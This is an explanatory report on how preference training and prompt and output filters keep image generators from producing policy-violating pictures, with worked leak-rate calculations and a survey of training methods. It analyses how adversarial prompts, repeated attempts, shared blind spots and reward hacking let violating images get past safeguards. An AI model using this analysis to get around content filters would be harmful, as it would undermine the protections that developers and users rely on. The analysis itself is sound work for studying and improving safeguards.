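# Preference training and content filters for image generators: how the two work together and where each fails

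## How an image generator is built, trained on preferences and filtered

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Companies offer these models through chat assistants, websites and programming interfaces, and people use them to make posters, slides, product shots and portraits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reported that the company's tools produced more than 3 billion images a week. Two months later, its *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) put the figure at 4 billion. At that rate, a mistake that occurs once in a million images occurs 4,000 times a week.

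No staff could look through that many pictures, so companies rely on two automatic safeguards. The first is preference training, in which they train a finished model further on human judgements of its pictures so that it tends to draw what people want and accept. The second is a set of filters around the model. A prompt filter checks the request before the model draws anything, and an output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Filters are one kind of censorship scheme, which is any rule or mechanism that stops a class of pictures from being made or shown without trying to improve the rest.

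### From prompt to picture

This section follows a harmless request, two green dogs in a city, from prompt to finished image. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the design of a current generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives the order in which the checks around a generator run in a public service (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model). The two documents describe different products, but together they cover the whole process.

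At OpenAI, a large language model first checks the request against the company's content policy. If the policy forbade green dogs, the user would get a refusal at this stage and the image model would never run. Once a request reaches the image system, a "safety reasoning model" checks all the text and any photographs the user has uploaded, and can stop the job. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common, simpler type of prompt filter, which measures how close the prompt is to a fixed list of NSFW words ("not safe for work", meaning sexual and other explicit content).

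Many users write only a few words, but generators do better with detailed prompts. Qwen-Image-2.0 therefore has a prompt enhancer, a language model with 9 billion parameters that adds details about light, materials and layout. Because the generator may receive a different prompt from the one the user typed, a prompt filter that checks only the original can miss something the enhancer added.

A text encoder then turns the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Qwen-Image-2.0's text encoder is Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images.

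Then comes the drawing itself. Qwen-Image-2.0 is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. It learns to do this from pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, write the spoiled picture as

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

where x₀ is a clean picture, ε is random noise and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5 the mixture is half picture, half noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded prompt, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture the system begins with pure noise at t = 1 and moves the opposite way in small steps. The full Qwen model takes 40 of them. The team also made a faster version that takes 4, with results it considers visually comparable.

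No step in that procedure applies a content rule. The encoded prompt steers the noise towards green dogs because of what the model learned from captioned pictures, and a prompt for a forbidden scene steers it in the same way, as far as the training data allow.

All of this happens in a compressed space. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks pictures sixteenfold in each direction and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining point. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 points, which holds about a twelfth as many numbers as the original colour values. After the last denoising step, a decoder expands the grid back into pixels, and there is no finished picture to check until then.

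OpenAI's safety reasoning model makes that check and blocks the image if it finds a breach of policy. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler type of output filter, which measures how close the picture is to a set of explicit reference images. The picture of the dogs passes, and the user sees it.

Using both a prompt filter and an output filter helps because each covers a weakness of the other. The prompt filter can save money by blocking a request before the generator does any work, but it checks only the words, which don't fully determine what the image will contain. In their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025) point out that diffusion models may produce explicit or violent imagery that nobody asked for, because their training data contained it. An output filter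 can check the image itself, but only after the company has paid to generate it.

### Generators inside a chat model

Some newer generators produce a picture as a sequence of pieces instead of by denoising. These autoregressive models predict each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model produces a sentence. OpenAI (2025) describes the image generation it added to GPT-4o as autoregressive and built into ChatGPT, unlike its older DALL·E, which is a diffusion model.

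For the safeguards, where the generator sits in the system matters more than how it works. A chat model that receives the request first can refuse it or rewrite it before any drawing starts. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, describes a "thinking" mode in which the company trained the model to turn adversarial prompts into safe requests. An adversarial prompt is written to get a picture the safeguards should prevent, and OpenAI wrote 3,112 of them for its April test. In thinking mode, such a prompt may produce a harmless picture instead of an error message.

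This is convenient for the user but makes it hard to tell which safeguard prevented a forbidden picture. The generator may be unable to draw it, or the chat model may have sent the generator a different prompt.

### Where the safeguards act

*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from diffusion models, sorts protections into four types: filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model's parameters, guidance during generation, and screening afterwards. It counts prompt checks as guidance, but this report's table gives them a separate row because they run before generation begins and fail for different reasons.

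| Where it acts | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes unwanted pictures before the model learns from them | The NSFW filter, one of eight filters in the first training stage of the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| The model's weights | Changes the model so that it draws unwanted pictures less often | Preference training on safety judgements; concept erasure, as in *AEGIS* |
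| Generation | Steers the drawing while it is under way | Censored sampling, which draws from the model's own distribution, reweighted so that unwanted pictures become rare |
| The request | Refuses before the model draws | The policy check at OpenAI |
| The finished picture | Withholds it from the user | Output blocking at OpenAI |

Filtering the training data or altering the weights changes the model itself, so anyone who downloads an open model also gets the effect, but not the filters that run on a company's servers. *AEGIS* argues for fine-tuning partly on the ground that a model that has lost a concept needs no external detector, which leaves an attacker no detector to evade. The paper proposes a method of this kind itself, and its argument holds only to the extent that the concept is really gone. Filters have the practical advantage that a company can replace them without retraining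 the generator.

Cleaning the training data may not stop a model from generating violating images, those that break the developer's content policy. A model can draw a green dog, though few photographs show one, by combining what it learned about green things with what it learned about dogs. It may assemble a violating image in the same way, from parts that each passed the data filter.

### Three meanings of an aligned picture

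Aligning an image model with human values can mean that raters like its pictures, that the pictures match the prompt, or that they break no content rule. Lamba and colleagues include all three in a single definition of alignment, but a picture can easily meet one criterion and fail another. If the prompt asks for two green dogs in a city, raters might like a beautiful painting of one brown dog, which doesn't match the prompt, and dislike a clumsy sketch that does. A picture can also be attractive and match its prompt but show a scene that the content policy forbids.

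Preference training for image generators first aimed to make images match their prompts. Developers of language models had already trained them on people's judgements of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to the image model Stable Diffusion in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They used a simpler, weighted form of ordinary training and left reinforcement learning for later work. Fan and colleagues added reinforcement learning the same year with a method called DPOK, as Lamba and colleagues recount.

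Lee and colleagues' labellers saw three pictures made from the same prompt and marked each one "good" or "bad" according to whether it matched the prompt. They did not judge whether a picture was decent or harmful. The prompts asked for a certain number of objects, a colour, a background or some combination. Stable Diffusion was poor at counting. The labellers marked 34 per cent of the pictures good when the prompt specified a number, against 70 per cent when it specified a colour.

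People cannot mark every picture that an image generator makes during training, so Lee and colleagues used people's marks to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score any picture. If the prompt asks for two green dogs, the reward model should score a picture of two green dogs above a picture of three. Xu and colleagues build theirs from a model that handles images and text and gives a probability to each mark from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the marks, weighted by their probabilities, so a picture with a 70 per cent probability of a 4 and a 30 per cent probability of a 5 scores 4.3.

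A reward model only approximates human judgement, so training hard against it can produce pictures that score well without being any better. This is called reward hacking. A common way to limit it is to penalise the model for moving too far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training. For example, if a reward model favours strong colours, training can make pictures of dogs more and more lurid. The penalty grows as the pictures move away from what the reference model would have produced.

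Preference training has since become ordinary industrial practice. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and several large video generators among the models trained this way. In Qwen's case, at least, the training still rewards mostly the same qualities as early preference training did. For text-to-image generation, Xu and colleagues use one reward for the match to the prompt, one for aesthetic quality and one for portraits, which covers anatomy, skin and hair texture, and facial attractiveness. None of these rewards measures whether an image breaks a content rule.

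Rewarding a model for matching the prompt can conflict with content rules. The reward that Xu and colleagues use penalises pictures that omit or contradict what the user specified, so an accurate picture of a forbidden scene scores higher on that measure than a harmless substitute. Unless a developer adds a reward for safety, this kind of preference training makes the model follow every prompt more closely, including adversarial ones. Developers relied mainly on filters to enforce content rules, and researchers only later used preference training to reduce harmful content.

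### Counting failures

OpenAI's April test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 measured how often the model produced violating images and how often the filters caught them. In the standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, marked 685 of them as violating. The prompt and output filters together caught 658 of those.

Recall is the share of violating images that a filter catches, here 658 of 685, or 96.1 per cent. The leak rate is the share of requests that end with a violating image being shown, here 27 of 3,112, or 0.9 per cent. The same 27 images are 3.9 per cent of all violating images, so the failure rate depends on whether one divides by violating images or by requests. If the generator draws fewer violating images, the leak rate can fall even if the filters catch the same share of them.

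OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations and warns that they do not reflect what users normally ask for, so neither rate describes everyday use. Multiplying 0.9 per cent by 4 billion pictures a week would therefore not give a valid estimate of weekly violations.

Both rates also leave out over-refusal, which means blocking a request or picture that the policy allows. For example, a filter might reject an advertisement for nude-coloured shoes because of the word "nude". A filter that blocked every request would have perfect recall and a leak rate of zero, but it would be useless. OpenAI's April results include no figure for over-refusal.

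## What theory predicts about each layer

Given a prompt c, a text-to-image model can draw many different pictures, each picture x with some probability p(x | c). Preference training and filters both change these probabilities. A short calculation shows that their ideal forms do so in the same way, and it gives the conditions under which each should fail.

### The target of preference training

Preference training trades reward against distance from the reference model, which developers usually measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each picture that the trained model draws, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is to draw it than the reference model, then average over all its pictures. The result is zero if the two models draw every picture equally often, and positive otherwise. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, write the goal as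 maximising

average of r(x, c) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where r(x, c) is the score of picture x for prompt c, p_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of distance. The penalty matters even if the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out for text models that without it the best possible model produces only its top-scoring output. Everyone who asked for two green dogs would get the same two dogs.

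The best model under this goal has an exact formula. Dividing the goal by β and writing out the KL divergence turns it into the average, over the trained model's pictures, of

r(x, c)/β + log p_ref(x | c) − log p(x | c)

The first two terms together are the logarithm of p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β). These products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z(c) be their sum over all pictures, and define

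p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

The goal divided by β then equals log Z(c) − KL(p ‖ p*). Training cannot change Z(c), which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when KL(p ‖ p*) is zero, which happens only when p equals p*. Manujith and colleagues give this derivation in full, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) has a shorter one for β = 1.

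The formula is easy to use for comparing images because Z(c) cancels. Suppose every violating image scores lower than every acceptable one by the same amount, Δ. Ideal training then divides the odds of a violating image by exp(Δ/β). A gap of 3.9β divides them by about 50. Halving β would square that factor, to about 2,500, but would also double the weight of every other reward difference, including the reward model's mistakes.

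Developers therefore cannot just keep lowering β until violating images disappear. Manujith and colleagues write that training changes little if β is too high, and that the model starts reward hacking if β is too low. When they trained the open image model SDXL at six values of β, the lowest value gave the worst average on PickScore, a reward model that predicts which of two pictures people prefer.

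### A filter as a reward

Let a(x) be the chance that an output filter accepts picture x. Among the pictures that pass, the probabilities are

p(x | c) · a(x) / A(c)

where A(c) is the acceptance rate, the share of all pictures for that prompt that pass. Now put r = log a and β = 1 into the formula for p*. Since exp(log a) is a, the numerator becomes p_ref · a and Z(c) becomes A(c), so the two formulas are identical. A filter that passes every acceptable picture and one violating image in 50 has the same effect as a reward of 0 for the former and −3.9 for the latter. One that never passes a violating image corresponds to a reward of minus infinity.

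In principle, a filter could also produce the whole effect of ideal preference training without changing the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that, if no reward exceeds r_max, accepting each of the reference model's pictures with probability exp((r − r_max)/β) yields exactly p*. But the filter would have to reject a great many pictures. One that scored 10β below r_max would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted.

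It takes fewer resources to draw several pictures and keep the best, which, as Lamba and colleagues note, improves the output without changing the model. Anil and colleagues prove that this also solves a KL-regularised problem, with a reshaped reward. When the system draws two pictures, each one's chance of being kept is the share of the model's pictures that it outscores. A developer can then train the model on the kept pictures, which builds the filter's effect into the weights.

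A pure censorship scheme has the same a(x) for every acceptable picture, so it doesn't change their relative frequencies. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning on a rule in this way is the only method with that property. Preference training usually scores beauty and fidelity to the prompt too, so it also changes which acceptable pictures people get. Censored sampling, as Yoon, Myoung and colleagues define it in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (2023), steers the denoising towards the same product p · a. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) calls this kind of reweighting reward tilting and uses it to compare methods that change how a finished model generates samples.

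A prompt filter also fits the formula, but its factor a depends only on the prompt c. It multiplies the probability of every picture for a given prompt by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. A prompt that passes the filter therefore produces the same mix of pictures as it would without the filter.

### Where training misses its target

A filter computes a(x) for each picture, whereas training has to build the factor exp(r/β) into the weights for all prompts at once, from a limited number of examples. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways alignment can fail. The developer can choose a target that does not capture what people want, or the model can fall short of the target. Preference training has both problems, while a filter that redraws until a picture passes has only the first, because it applies a(x) exactly, even if a(x) is badly chosen.

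Diffusion models make the target especially hard to reach. The penalty in the formula applies to finished pictures, but the probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture is infeasible to compute because many denoising paths lead to it. Developers therefore often penalise changes along the path instead. Anil and colleagues note that this path penalty is an upper bound on the one in the formula. It can also penalise harmless changes. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) observes that a common version penalises a model for taking a different path to the same pictures.

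The path penalty also changes the optimum. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) trace the error to the random noise from which each picture starts. Training does not change how often each starting noise occurs, and the path penalty balances reward against distance separately for each one. If a starting noise nearly always leads to a violating image, p* would give most of that noise's share of the probability to other pictures, but under the path penalty the noise keeps its share. They show that in the extreme case, where the model adds no further noise and the starting noise determines the picture, the optimum is the unchanged model. They fix the error by adding noise on a particular schedule during training, which makes the finished picture independent of the starting noise.

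Because training falls short of its target, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, argue for using both layers. They train a text model towards the filtered distribution and then let it write until an output passes the filter. Call the perfectly filtered reference model g, the trained model q and the trained model with the filter q′. They prove that

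KL(g ‖ q) = KL(g ‖ q′) − log(acceptance rate of q)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so each is at most KL(g ‖ q). Better training therefore lowers the upper limit on both how far the output departs from the ideal and how many drafts the system discards. The guarantee assumes a rule that a program can check without error, such as whether a text contains a given word. No program can check a picture for policy violations that reliably, so for image generators the guarantee is limited by the filter's recall.

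### Refusing and redrawing

When an output filter blocks a picture, the system can refuse the request or draw again until a picture passes. The pictures that users see have the same mix in both cases, but the leak rates differ, because redrawing replaces each refusal with a picture that may itself be a missed violation. Let v be the share of violating images, R the filter's recall, and suppose that the filter never blocks an acceptable picture. The leak rates are

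refusing: v(1 − R)

redrawing: v(1 − R) / (1 − vR)

If 60 per cent of the images for a prompt are violating and the filter's recall is 90 per cent, refusing when an image is flagged lets a violating image through 6 per cent of the time, while redrawing until an image passes does so 13 per cent of the time. Redrawing also takes more computation, because the average number of draws is one divided by the acceptance rate, or 2.2 here. For a prompt that produces a violating image once in a thousand draws, the two leak rates are almost equal, and redrawing spares an innocent user a refusal. For a prompt that mostly produces violating images, refusing is clearly safer.

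### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model generates a violating image 2 per cent of the time on ordinary prompts and 60 per cent on a certain adversarial prompt. Preference training divides the odds of a violating image by 50. An output filter with 90 per cent recall blocks every image it flags.

On the adversarial prompt, the odds of generating an image that should be blocked start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Training lowers them to 0.03, a probability of 0.03/1.03, or 2.9 per cent. The filter misses a tenth of those images, so the leak rate is about 0.29 per cent.

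Suppose a second adversarial prompt produces violating pictures from the reference model just as often, but is of a kind the reward model never learned to score. Training only halves the odds of a violating picture, to 0.75, so 43 per cent of the pictures are violating. These pictures also look unlike the filter's training examples, so its recall drops to 60 per cent and the leak rate is about 17 per cent.

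| Prompt | Violating, reference model | Training divides the odds by | Violating after training | Recall | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 50 | 0.04% | 90% | 0.004% |
| Adversarial, familiar | 60% | 50 | 2.9% | 90% | 0.29% |
| Adversarial, unfamiliar | 60% | 2 | 43% | 60% | 17% |

Both layers still reduce unwanted images on the unfamiliar prompt, but these images get through almost 60 times as often as on the familiar one. The weaker training accounts for a factor of about 15 and the weaker filter for a factor of 4. A developer who tested only familiar prompts would miss both weaknesses.

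### Repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can try again. If every try has the same chance p of success, and the result of one try has no bearing on the next, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violating image is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a leak rate of 0.29 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is about 25 per cent. At a leak rate of 17 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is about 85 per cent.

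The independence assumption is reasonable when a user submits the same prompt repeatedly, with fresh noise each time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and checks it against records of repeated attempts to get forbidden answers from language models. The results followed the formula for each of 159 prompts individually.

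Averages over many prompts do not follow the formula, because p varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the average is 0.29 per cent because 1 per cent of prompts leak 29 per cent of the time and the rest never leak. A hundred tries at a randomly chosen prompt would then have about a 1 per cent chance of producing at least one leak, not the 25 per cent that the formula gives. But a user who has found one of the leaky prompts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding within ten tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the related point that much of the risk in a large service often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. An average leak rate over a few thousand test prompts is a poor guide to how often the worst prompt among billions will leak.

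Users also learn from refusals. If they reword a prompt after each one, p may rise with each try, which would make the formula's result too low. The result is too high if the company suspends accounts after several refusals, because users then get fewer tries.

### Layers with the same blind spot

The worked example multiplied the violating share by the filter's miss rate. This is correct only if the developer measured recall on the violating pictures that the trained model still generates. Recall measured on other pictures can be badly misleading, because the two layers may fail on the same cases.

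Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Even a small overlap matters, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains for industrial safety systems. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 100 cases fail together once in 10,000, but a shared fault that disables both once in 1,000 cases raises that rate roughly elevenfold.

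Layers can fail together even if they share no parts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's result that varying difficulty is enough to make independently developed programs fail together. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of an easy half of the cases and 19 per cent of a hard half, each misses 10 per cent overall. Both miss the same case 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 1 per cent given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

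Preference training makes the problem worse when the reward model and the filter learned from the same labels. On the earlier prompt, 60 of every 100 pictures from the reference model are violating. If 54 of these are plain violations, which both the reward model and the filter recognise, and 6 are odd ones, which both take for acceptable, the ratio of plain to odd to acceptable pictures is 54 to 6 to 40. Training that divides the weight of the plain kind by 50 and leaves the other two in their old proportion changes this to 1.08 to 6 to 40. Violating pictures fall from 60 to 15 per cent of the total, but most of those that remain are odd, and the filter passes all the odd ones. The leak rate is therefore 12.7 per cent. A developer who measured 90 per cent recall before training and applied it to the remaining 15 per cent would expect 1.5 per cent.

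Without preference training, the filter would have leaked only 6 per cent, because it would have refused the 54 requests that produced plain violations. Training turns most of those refusals into pictures, some of them odd violations, much as redrawing does. The result is sensitive to the assumption that the reward model cannot detect odd violations at all. If training also halved the weight of odd violations, the leak rate would be 6.8 per cent, close to that of the filter alone.

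### Five predictions

1. Finite rewards make violating images rare but never impossible. The factor exp(r/β) is always above zero, so p* keeps every picture that the reference model could draw. Kim and colleagues note the same limit in text models, where fine-tuning never gives any word a probability of exactly zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove, for text models that meet their assumptions, that some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare without removing it. In a test, a trained model without filters should still produce violating images if the testers draw enough pictures. A clean result from a small test would not refute this: a model with a true rate of 0.29 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of producing no violating image in 1,000 draws.

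2. Preference training protects least on prompts unlike its data. The training goal is an average over a set of prompts, and a prompt that is absent from the set contributes nothing to it. Any protection there has to carry over from other prompts. Lamba and colleagues warn that the feedback may not cover all the prompts that matter. To test the prediction, researchers should compare the factor by which training divides the odds on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Raw percentages can mislead, since the same factor of 50 cuts a 2 per cent rate 49-fold but a 60 per cent rate only 21-fold.

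3. A prompt filter fails when its interpretation of a request differs from the generator's. The filter has to predict from the words what the generator will draw, and the two often use different language models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, admittedly contrived ones, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain adversarial prompts from innocent ones. For image generators, misses should cluster where the two interpretations diverge, and should become rarer if the filter uses the generator's own text encoder and checks the final, enhanced prompt.

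4. An output filter fails on pictures unlike its training examples. Recall should drop on new styles, new subjects and pictures from a newer generator. It may also drop after preference training or censoring, which change the mix of pictures that reach the filter. Yoon and colleagues allow for this when most of a model's pictures are unwanted, by collecting fresh labels on the pictures that their first round of censoring lets through.

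5. Two layers built from the same classifier or the same labels share blind spots, so multiplying their miss rates gives too low a figure. The test is to count the violating images that both layers miss and compare the count with the product. Overlap varies even among text monitors: in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one pair missed 163 of 344 requests where independence predicts 149, and another missed 190 where it predicts 192. Some overlap comes merely from hard cases, which for text models explain most of the correlation according to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). A fair test therefore compares layers with shared labels against layers with separate labels on equally difficult requests, and the prediction fails if the first group has no more joint misses than the second.

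## Experiments on training image models with human preferences

The predictions above concern violating images, but most experiments on preference training measured whether people, or models of people's taste, liked the pictures better afterwards. These experiments still show what preference training can do to an image model and how it goes wrong.

### Building a reward model

Many of the experiments use the same reward model, ImageReward. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built it from DiffusionDB, an open collection of 1.8 million prompts by real users. They selected 10,000 varied prompts and four to nine pictures for each. An annotation company supplied the raters, who first had to pass a test of whether their ratings agreed with the researchers'.

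For each prompt, a rater first flagged any problems in the text. The rater then scored every picture from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity (a unicorn, for example, should have one horn), and ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies, sexual content or violence. Finally, the rater ranked the pictures from best to worst. After two months the team had usable rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs of pictures with one ranked above the other.

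The instructions told raters to rank a less toxic picture above a more toxic one, even if the more toxic one matched the prompt better. A much better match could still rank higher if it was only slightly harmful and the subject was not sensitive. Nudity was acceptable when the prompt called for art, but not in pictures of real people. Raters could skip a limited number of tasks that made them uncomfortable, such as those showing gore or pornography, so the worst pictures may have received fewer rankings.

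The data contained few sexual or violent pictures, partly because DiffusionDB had already filtered its prompts. Raters found distorted bodies in 21 per cent of the pictures, toxic content in 1.4 per cent, sexual content in 0.52 per cent and violence in 0.09 per cent. At four to nine pictures per prompt, that is between 185 and 415 sexual pictures and between about 30 and 70 violent ones. A reward model can learn a lot about distorted bodies from this data, but very little about violence.

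The training loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(x₊, c) − r(x₋, c))

where x₊ is the picture that the rater preferred, x₋ is the other one, c is the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred picture is ahead by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 points to all of those scores would leave the loss unchanged, so no particular score separates acceptable pictures from ones that break the rules. One picture still gets the highest score even when all the pictures for a prompt break the rules.

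ImageReward picked the same winner as the human rater in 65.1 per cent of 6,399 test pairs, where guessing would get 50 per cent. CLIP, a general model of how well pictures and texts match, scored 54.8 per cent, and PickScore 62.8 per cent. ImageReward's score is close to the rate at which people agree with each other: on a separate set of pairs, two annotators agreed 65.3 per cent of the time and two researchers 71.2 per cent. The test may have been slightly easy, since its prompts came from annotators who agreed more with the researchers.

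The overall accuracy barely measures how well a reward model judges harmful pictures. If the test pairs had the same mix as the whole collection, about 1 per cent of them contained a sexual picture. A reward model that got all of those pairs wrong would lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

A developer with a reward model wants to make high-scoring pictures more probable, but the probability of a diffusion model's finished picture is infeasible to compute. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with a method called DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision.

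At each step the model receives the prompt, the step number and a partly denoised picture, and its decision is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. The model predicts an average for that next picture and the sampler adds random noise of known size, so the probability of each step has a simple formula. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished picture.

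Training draws a batch of pictures, scores them, and changes the weights in the direction given by the average of

r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Here x₀ is the finished picture, and ∇ log p is the change to the weights that would most increase the probability of the step the model took. In practice, Black and colleagues subtract the average reward for the prompt from each picture's reward and divide by the spread of rewards for that prompt. The update then raises the probability of every step that led to an above-average picture and lowers the probability of every step that led to a below-average one. This procedure is called a policy gradient.

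The method is imprecise because all 50 steps share one score, so an early step that set the number of dogs gets the same credit as a late step that touched up their fur. But it works with any score, including one that has no useful gradient, such as the size of the image file.

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several such scores. One was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which other researchers had fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Training with the names of 45 common animals as prompts shifted the model's output from fairly natural pictures to artistic drawings. The change carried over very well to animals outside the training list and less well to household objects.

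A second experiment rewarded the model for pictures that matched their prompts. The original model never correctly drew one of these, a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would have produced no successes to reinforce. It improved when the team also trained it on easier prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward was not meant to encourage that. Both results matter for safeguards because they show that training on some prompts can change a model's behaviour on others, including in ways nobody chose.

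Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, DPOK, at the same time. They used ImageReward as the reward and added a KL penalty, computed along the denoising path, for moving away from the reference model. In a test on a single prompt, for a green rabbit, training without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it gave high reward and aesthetic scores. Eight human raters compared DPOK with supervised training on high-scoring pictures and, on average, preferred DPOK for both image quality and match to the prompt.

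Training on 104 prompts at once raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55. The LAION aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, rose from 5.39 to 5.43. Checking a model with a second score it was not trained on has since become the usual precaution, though it only helps if the two scores have different faults.

These early methods did not scale easily. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues report that DDPO was stable on about 400 prompts but not on much larger sets. They replaced the policy gradient with a regression and trained on more than 100,000 prompts. Their method generates two images for each prompt and trains the model so that the difference in their rewards can be predicted from how much each image's probability has changed relative to the reference model.

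### Following the gradient of the reward

A reward model is a neural network, so its gradient shows how a small change in each pixel would change the score. Backpropagation carries this gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps to the image model's weights. Training can then use information about how to improve each part of the picture, rather than a single score for the whole.

Backpropagating through every denoising step takes a great deal of memory, which is partly why Fan and colleagues chose the policy gradient. Xu, Liu and colleagues developed ReFL, a method that uses less memory. They had noticed that ImageReward's scores did not separate good pictures from bad ones in the first 15 of 40 steps, but usually did after step 30. ReFL therefore runs the early steps normally, stops at a random point among the last ten, predicts the finished picture directly from there and backpropagates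 through that one step. Training became unstable when they always used the last step. They also mixed in ordinary training on captioned pictures to prevent overfitting.

Human raters preferred ReFL's pictures to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8 per cent of comparisons on real users' prompts. The ImageReward team also applied Lee and colleagues' weighted training with the same reward model, but it won only 39.5 per cent of comparisons against the original, so it made the pictures worse. The method had succeeded on Lee and colleagues' simple prompts, but it did not work on real users' prompts.

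If the reward model has a flaw, this method trains the image model to exploit it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which presents a related method called DRaFT, reports that the image model often collapses to producing a single high-reward image.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the human choices themselves. It starts from the formula for the ideal model p* in the previous section, which one can rearrange to give the reward:

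r(x, c) = β log [p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + β log Z(c)

Z(c) again cancels in the difference between the rewards of two pictures for the same prompt. Putting the difference into the pairwise loss that ImageReward uses gives a loss that contains only the trained model p and the reference model:

−log σ(β log [p(x₊ | c) / p_ref(x₊ | c)] − β log [p(x₋ | c) / p_ref(x₋ | c)])

For a language model this is easy to compute. For a diffusion model the probabilities are again out of reach, and Diffusion-DPO, as the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, applies the loss to the whole denoising path instead. In practice training adds noise to both pictures and compares how well the two models predict it. Let e(x) be the trained model's squared error on picture x minus the reference model's. The loss becomes

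−log σ(−k · [e(x₊) − e(x₋)])

where k is a positive number that grows with β. The loss falls when the trained model gets better than the reference model at denoising the preferred picture, or worse at denoising the rejected one. It can even fall when the model gets worse at both. If e is 0.01 for the preferred picture and 0.05 for the rejected one, the difference is negative and the loss is lower than at the start.

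Lamba and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO's developers applied it to SDXL with 851,000 pairs. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) later compared it with other methods. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of users' choices between pictures, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76 and left its aesthetic score unchanged at 5.99. Human raters in that paper preferred its own method, DMPO, to every rival, including Diffusion-DPO. Their ratings don't measure how much Diffusion-DPO improved on plain SDXL.

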